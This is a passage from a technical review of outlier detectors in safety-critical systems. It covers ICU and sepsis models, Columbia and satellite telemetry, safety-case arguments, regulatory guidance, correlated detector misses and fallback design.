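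The evidence is thin. Jaiswal and colleagues worked out the time of the accident, 01:15 on 24 August, by inspecting the same sensor data, a step they describe as subjective. A detector that agrees with them has therefore found a pattern that people could also see in the recordings. The label does not establish how serious the event was, though it may well have been a real hazard. The researchers also searched for the best settings for each detector, but had no second labelled event on which to check the result.

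Averaging over one-minute intervals can also hide short events. If a vehicle strikes a bridge and the vibration lasts one second, it affects only five of the 300 readings in that minute, so averaging would shrink the peak by a factor of 60. Keeping each minute's largest value as well as its average would preserve the peak.

### Patients from groups missing in the training data

In medicine, an unfamiliar patient may have ordinary values on every measurement. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether outlier scores could identify such patients. They trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of each stay. One data set contained 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and the other 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Each stay had 588 features, such as the highest, lowest and average values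 of a measurement over different parts of the 48 hours.

Medical professionals helped the researchers choose groups of patients that a hospital might see for the first time after installing a model. These included newborns, patients of a particular sex or ethnicity, emergency admissions, and people with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disease. The researchers removed one group from the training data, then checked whether a score could separate its members from other patients.

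Most of the scores measured a neural network's uncertainty, for example by comparing the predictions of several networks. Two worked more like the density methods in this reference: the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and probabilistic PCA, which fits a Gaussian that varies mainly along a few directions.

Only the newborns stood out. All the scores failed on the other groups, although the two density-type scores did better than the uncertainty scores.

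The density-type scores were clearly better at detecting faulty data. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for all test patients, as a unit error might. For most of the neural networks, the AUROC fell well below 0.5 as the error grew, meaning that they assigned lower uncertainty to corrupted records than to correct ones. The density-type scores did not have this problem. They also did best when the researchers trained on one of the two data sets and treated the other as foreign.

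Ulmer and colleagues measured novelty rather than harm, and a model may predict deaths just as well for a new group as for the others. A group may also overlap so much with the other patients that no score could flag it without flagging many of them. The researchers used a statistical test to count the features that differed between each group and the remaining patients, but with thousands of patients such a test can detect very small differences.

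That test also suggests a better way to notice a new population. A hospital can compare averages across several hundred recent patients with averages across the training data, which can reveal a change too small to see in any one patient. Such a change would be a reason to check the model, but it would not show which patients the model is wrong about.

Later work on tabular data shows why flagging every new group may be the wrong goal. Wu and colleagues want a detector to accept new entities (people or organisations) whose records belong to known classes and reject only unknown classes. On one gesture dataset, the tabular model TabPFN had a median confidence of 0.98 for familiar entities, 0.51 for new entities and 0.76 for unknown classes, so confidence ranked new entities as more unusual than unknown classes. A distance score detected the unknown class with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with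 0.18 for confidence, but it also flagged the new entities. A hospital trying to detect an unknown disease would face the same conflict whenever it admitted patients from a new region.

### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's reaction to an infection. COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it and declines to predict for unfamiliar cases. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it works each hour:

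1. An encoder network turns the patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a list of 40 numbers, giving older measurements less weight.
2. The model compares this list with two stored sets of training cases, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. For each set, it calculates p, the share of stored cases that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If p is above 5% for either set, a second network predicts the risk of sepsis. Otherwise the model reports the case as "indeterminate".

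The outlier score in step 3 is based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as vectors. The model adds up the similarities between the new case and all the stored ones and reverses the sign:

η = −Σ (H · Hⱼ)/(‖H‖ ‖Hⱼ‖).

This sum depends only on the angle between the new case and the average direction of the set. The score therefore resembles a distance from a single centre and, like a single Gaussian, works poorly on data with several groups. A rare type of patient can look unusual even if the set contains several close matches.

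The calculation of p comes from conformal prediction, but the usual guarantee, which would limit refusals of familiar cases to about 5%, does not apply. Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored cases according to how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, so stored and new cases are not exchangeable. The actual refusal rates were higher:

| Unit | Hours without sepsis refused | Hours with sepsis refused |
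|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from two hospital systems. Because the researchers had chosen the stored sets to avoid missing sepsis, the model refused septic cases about half as often as others. In a typical group of patients, about 1% of those with sepsis had every relevant hour refused. In every group, the model raised at least one correct alarm for more than 90% of patients with sepsis. Patients were labelled as septic using a clinical definition based on organ failure and on whether doctors had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. The labels therefore concern harm, unlike those for the patient groups in *Trust Issues*.

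At the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the refusals for the reduction, but the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of older measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the refusals.

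The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Reported precision rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, so if false alarms fell by 85%, correct alarms must have fallen by nearly as much. But COMPOSER still flagged 79% of the hours with sepsis, so the simpler network cannot have had six times as many correct alarms. The false-alarm and precision figures were probably calculated by counting alarms in different ways.

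Some of the false alarms may still have been useful, because about half were for patients who met at least one of six conditions within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator or developing sepsis later than the model had predicted.

Those results come from recorded data. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER in live use at two emergency departments in San Diego, where it displayed its warnings to nurses. They compared care and survival before and after its introduction among 6,217 adults with sepsis, from January 2021 to April 2023. The commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* praises their study for showing a significant improvement.

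This is stronger evidence of practical value than any test on recordings, but it concerns the whole system. Other changes in care over those 28 months could have contributed to the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much the refusals helped. It is also unclear how staff should respond to a refusal. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest matching the response to the reason, such as ordering more laboratory tests when too much data is missing.

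### One strain gauge on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, after foam damaged its left wing at launch. Its sensor data show that the first sign of a fatal fault can appear in a single channel.

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, designed for equipment that is hard to simulate, learns normal behaviour automatically from recordings of normal operation (Iverson, 2005, *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*). The engineers who reconstructed the Columbia accident made a similar comparison by hand, looking for readings that differed from those of earlier flights or from what their specialists expected (Data Review and Timeline Reconstruction Team, 2003).

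The earliest abnormal reading came from a strain gauge inside Columbia's left wing, according to Furniss and Warwick's report on the investigation for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The reading started to rise 270 seconds after re-entry began. The first abnormal event in the telemetry, an increase in yaw, came 206 seconds later. By the end, numerous sensors had failed or had recorded the destruction spreading through the wing, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003).

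Checking each channel separately would have been more likely to flag the gauge early than summing a score over all channels. But the gauge's readings were stored on a recorder that searchers later found in the debris, so nobody on the ground could have seen them during the flight. Even with an immediate alarm, the crew could have done little because they could not break off the re-entry. A detector would have had to find the damage while the shuttle was still in orbit to prevent the accident.

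### Why the detectors missed events

Many satellite events consist of ordinary values in the wrong context. In Mission 1, 83 of the 196 anomalies and rare nominal events (42%) never left the normal range on any channel. In Mission 2, 59 of 644 (9%) never did. Fixed limits cannot detect these events. During one Mission 2 anomaly, which lasted almost ten hours, one channel diverged from another, and operators could notice this only by comparing the two over a suitable period. Engineers who know that two sensors should agree can add the difference between their readings as a feature.

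Other events are visible in only a few channels, and variation in the healthy channels can hide them. Still others are visible only in channels the detector does not receive. In Mission 1, 32 of the 196 events affected a single channel. One 15-hour anomaly was hard to see in the six-channel group but much clearer in three other channels. The neural-network detectors missed it when given only the six channels, but all of them found it when given every channel.

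However, adding channels can lower precision. When Kotowski and colleagues trained pruned Telemanom on all channels but tested it on the same six, it found 85% of events, up from 42%, but its precision fell from 99.9% to 4.3%. An engineer could instead run a separate detector for each subsystem, but these might miss faults that show up only in the relation between subsystems.

Slow change mainly causes false alarms in the satellite data. Several groups of channels drift severely in the last 18 months of Mission 1, so their normal readings differ from those in the first half, on which a detector may have been trained. Some channels also only increase, as a counter does, and soon exceed the range in the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector eventually raises a permanent alarm on such a channel, while an isolation forest can no longer detect a sudden jump in it. Using the change since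 the last reading as the feature avoids both problems. Slow change in some channels can also make it hard to tell when a real event began, as the people labelling one 11-day event in Mission 1 found.

Repeated faults in the training data may explain part of kNN's poor result on Mission 1, where it found only 45% of the anomalies on six channels. The mission's 200 labelled events fall into 22 classes, or about nine per class, so the training half probably contains earlier examples of many test anomalies. The satellite usually sampled its sensors about every 30 seconds, so a three-minute fault in the training half may have left six similar readings. With k = 5, a later fault of the same kind would have enough near neighbours to look normal. Telemanom, which was trained only on stretches without anomalies, found 93%. It also differs from kNN in other ways, so Kotowski and colleagues' results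 do not prove that the training data caused the gap. An engineer could test this by removing the labelled anomalies from the training half and running kNN again.

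## What can a safety case claim for an outlier detector?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. A detection rate measured on satellite or hospital recordings can be part of that evidence, but engineers still have to argue that detecting those events prevents harm.

A safety case starts from what the whole system must never do, and engineers derive requirements for each component from that. For example, if a landing system must never follow a badly wrong runway position, the network must be accurate enough, the outlier detector must catch unfamiliar images, and the fallback must take over in time. Hodge and colleagues advise making the detector's requirement measurable. Testers can check whether a detector catches 95% of the listed hazards at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but not whether it is "robust".

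### Evidence from design to retirement

Hodge and colleagues describe uses for outlier detectors before a system goes into service. During data collection, a detector can flag records that don't belong in the training set, or parts of the design domain that the training set barely covers. However, they cite a comparison of 20 detectors in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance, and many detectors could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

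During testing, flagged inputs show engineers where they need more data or a narrower design domain. A manufacturer can also make the detector's performance a condition for releasing the software. In operation, an alarm can trigger the fallback, and a rise in alarms can show that the environment has changed. The engineers may then have to revise the specification, model, detector and safety case.

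The review also warns against the common mistake of treating a detector's accuracy as the system's level of safety. A system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious accidents. The review also notes that an unfamiliar input may be harmless. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a detector that can't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones may stop it. Few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and fewer still report the worst-case time, which a safety case needs.

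### What regulators and standards ask for

The clearest official request for outlier detection comes from aviation. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) lists the requirements an applicant should write down for a machine-learning component, including "Detection of OoD input data", monitoring of the design domain and recording of data. This is a recommendation in a guidance document, not a legal requirement.

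The objective doesn't specify a technique or an acceptable miss rate. An applicant could try to meet it with a tail check on four image properties or with a kNN score on a network's features, although the two would miss very different images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its machine-learning component.

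Two newer EASA texts cannot oblige a manufacturer to install an outlier detector while they remain proposals. EASA (2026) released the first, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent, so a fallback could no longer count on a pilot in the cockpit. The second, NPA 2025-07, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that it is the first part of a two-stage proposal.

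ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction, either because a function is inadequate, as when a camera network overlooks an overturned lorry, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Both leave manufacturers to choose and justify their safety measures, so outlier detection is one option. The German standards body DIN has published *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), a specification for monitoring losses of performance that no attacker has caused.

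The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance after release, but FDA guidance is not binding. The draft also leaves the method open, so a manufacturer could, for example, compare the device's results with later diagnoses instead of using an outlier detector.

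How much evidence a detector needs depends on what relies on it. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. By that standard, a detector that only prompts a technician to take a second look needs less evidence than one that can shut down a machine.

### An example argument

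Suppose the pump with the failing bearing cools a chemical reactor. The engineers remove the faulty readings from the year's data and fit a kNN detector to several vibration features. Three alarms in a row start a standby pump and stop the main one. The safety case's claim that a failing bearing will not leave the reactor without cooling rests on five premises.

| Premise | Evidence for known hazards | If the hazard is unforeseen |
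|---|---|---|
| The engineers know how the bearing can fail | Repair records and expert analysis, which cannot prove that the list is complete | False by definition |
| Each kind of failure changes the vibration features | Tests with damaged bearings | May be false |
| The changed readings score above the threshold | Miss rate in tests with other damaged bearings | Miss rate unknown |
| Switching to the standby pump is safe | Trial switches at different loads | May be false, for example if dirty coolant has damaged both pumps |
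| The switch is complete before the reactor overheats | Measured delays and the fastest failure seen in tests | May be false if the fault develops faster |

Testing can support the last four premises for known hazards. With one reading a minute, three alarms in a row take up to three minutes from the start of the fault, if the detector flags every faulty reading. If the standby pump needs another minute, the whole response takes up to four. If engineers test 59 representative bearings and none seizes within 20 minutes of the first change in vibration, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such bearings seize that quickly.

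If tests support each of the last four premises with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80%, because each has up to a 5% chance of having passed its test wrongly and these chances can add up to 20%.

Scoring a prediction instead of the current reading can gain time for the switch. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor for an autonomous ship in which a simulated copy of the vessel predicts its next state and an autoencoder checks whether that state would be unfamiliar. The safety case then also depends on the prediction being accurate even when the ship is behaving strangely.

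### A claim that does not need a list of hazards

Engineers can avoid listing every hazard by claiming in the safety case only that the system never acts on an input farther than τ from its nearest stored training input. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ ensures this by rejecting all such inputs, whatever caused them, provided that the software works and the search is exact.

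A standard isolation forest cannot support this claim, because it can give temperatures of 91 °C and 400 °C the same score.

The narrower claim suits how engineers write safety cases. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety case assumes an intended operating domain, so it cannot guarantee safety outside that domain, even if the system would cope there. The detector helps keep the system near the conditions that the engineers tested.

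To conclude from this that the system is safe, the engineers must also show that it behaves safely whenever an input is that close to a stored one. This premise is false if a hazard can occur without changing the features. The aircraft record with the altitude error, which looked like ordinary take-off data, would pass the distance check and still lead to the wrong control value.

### Why two detectors miss the same inputs

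A safety case might claim that two detectors, each of which misses 10% of hazards, together miss only 1%. That is correct only if their misses are independent. In general, if both have a miss rate of m, the share of hazards that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0 this gives 1%, and with ρ = 1 it gives 10%, so the second detector adds nothing.

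Detectors trained on the same data will often miss the same hazards. Suppose 8% of hazards change none of the features that either detector receives. Both detectors miss all of these, and each independently misses another 2% of hazards for other reasons. Used together, they miss about 8.04% of hazards, only slightly fewer than the 10% that each misses on its own. The correlation between their misses is about 0.78.

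Contaminated training data has a similar effect. If the data includes readings from the failing bearing, both kNN and LOF can miss later faults of the same kind. Changing the algorithm helps only with misses caused by the algorithm itself, such as an isolation forest's difficulty with the stuck valve.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the monitored model, from "wrappers", which are separate models around it. They say wrappers give independent predictions. A separate model is easier to replace or adapt, but its misses may not be independent of the monitored model's errors if both learned from the same recordings.

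Engineers can test the combined detectors directly, without assuming that they fail independently. To show a combined miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, they need 299 hazards, and at least one detector must raise an alarm on each. In the runway study, all three monitors together still accepted more than half of the network's errors.

A rule-based check adds more independence because it does not learn from the training data. A limit of 100 °C works even if many engines in the training set were overheating. However, somebody has to think of the rule, and the limit may be wrong.

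Redundant sensors can reveal faults that no score on the original data could find. If a scaling error makes one altimeter report 2,000 feet while a second reads 20,000, the disagreement exposes the error. Dario and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors use redundant observations in this way, but that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Two cameras in the same fog, or two altimeters using the same faulty conversion software, will fail together. The best second source therefore measures something different and shares as little hardware, software and training data as possible with the first.

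Letting either detector trigger the fallback also increases false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is almost 2%. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate, from 10% to about 12% in the example with shared misses.

### When the fallback is dangerous

A common design, called Simplex, pairs a capable but complex controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller when safety is at risk. The safety case has to show that the simple controller can safely take over from any state in which the monitor might switch to it. For example, a controller verified only for gentle braking may not stop a vehicle in time if the alarm comes two metres before a wall.

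Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, show how much timing can matter. They gave a simulated car faulty route commands, such as ones that skipped a required checkpoint or led into a restricted area. When a monitor rejected a command, a fallback took over, which in their own method kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. The table gives averages over 108 runs for each monitor.

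| Monitor | Share of route faults detected | Fallbacks per run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Checks the current state of the mission | 41% | 30 | 44% |
| Checks only for local driving risks (ORCA) | 0% | 50 | 40% |
| Predicts whether the mission can still succeed | 59% | 5 | 73% |

The monitor that checked the current state detected 41% of the faults but did not improve the outcome. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened after the mission had already become much harder to complete. The predictive monitor detected only somewhat more faults and used the fallback far less, yet many more missions succeeded. None of these monitors is an outlier detector, and an incomplete mission is not necessarily an accident, but the experiment still shows why a detection rate cannot replace a test of the whole system, including the fallback.

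Handing control to a person is a fallback that also needs testing. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes about 79 seconds to cover three nautical miles, but about 7 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. A pilot who could easily take over at the start of the approach may have no time to understand a problem that appears near the end. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

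The hazard can also disable the fallback. Fog that hides the runway from the camera may hide it from the pilot too. A loss of electrical power may stop both the main pump and the standby. Engineers should therefore test the fallback under the conditions that trigger the alarm, as well as in normal conditions.

Some newer systems generate fallbacks while running. Hodge and colleagues describe one, FORTRESS, that uses large pretrained models to suggest safe goals for a robot and accepts a new fallback if it is not close to a known failure. This makes the system more flexible but brings back the problem of unforeseen hazards, because a plan can be far from every known failure and still be dangerous.

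### Keeping the argument valid

The safety case describes a particular model, detector and threshold, so a software update can invalidate it. Retraining a network changes its internal features, so the stored feature vectors and threshold no longer apply. Engineers then have to pass the training data through the new network, set a new threshold and repeat the hazard tests. They need the original sensor recordings to do this, so storing only the feature vectors is not enough.

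Retraining on flagged data stops false alarms, such as those caused by a new pump speed that turns out to be harmless. But someone may clear a real fault by mistake, and its readings will then be added to the training data. With k = 20 and one reading a minute, 20 minutes of closely similar faulty readings are enough for a kNN detector to score the next one as normal. An isolation forest reacts much more slowly, because 20 readings among a year's 525,600 will appear in only about one in a hundred of its subsamples of 256.

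The operator who silences an alarm should not be able to change the training data at the same time. A maintenance engineer could first confirm the cause of the alarm, and a second person could approve the new data. Before release, the updated detector should still catch every recorded hazard that the old one caught.

A safety case should account for the staff time needed to review alarms. Fifty pumps with one reading a minute produce 72,000 readings a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that means 72 false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, they take up 12 hours of staff time a day. If reviewers start skipping alarms, a safety case that assumes careful review of every alarm is no longer accurate.

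Reviewers who look only at alarms will never find the hazards the detector missed. They should also check some of the accepted readings, including a random sample and those just below the threshold. If a random sample of 299 accepted readings contains no hazards, reviewers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted readings are hazardous. Sampling can reveal a common problem, such as a badly set threshold, but it will rarely find a hazard that occurs once in a million readings. Accident reports, repair records and near misses are better sources for rare hazards, and engineers can replay the recordings from each event to see what score the detector gave.

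Such replays depend on good records. EASA's Issue 02 says that recorded data should support continuous safety assessment, monitoring by the applicant and accident investigation. It also recommends methods for detecting drift in those data. For an outlier detector, a useful record would include the input, the score, the threshold, the software version, the fallback's response and what the reviewer later found. A kNN detector can also store the nearest training readings, so the reviewer can see what it compared the input with.
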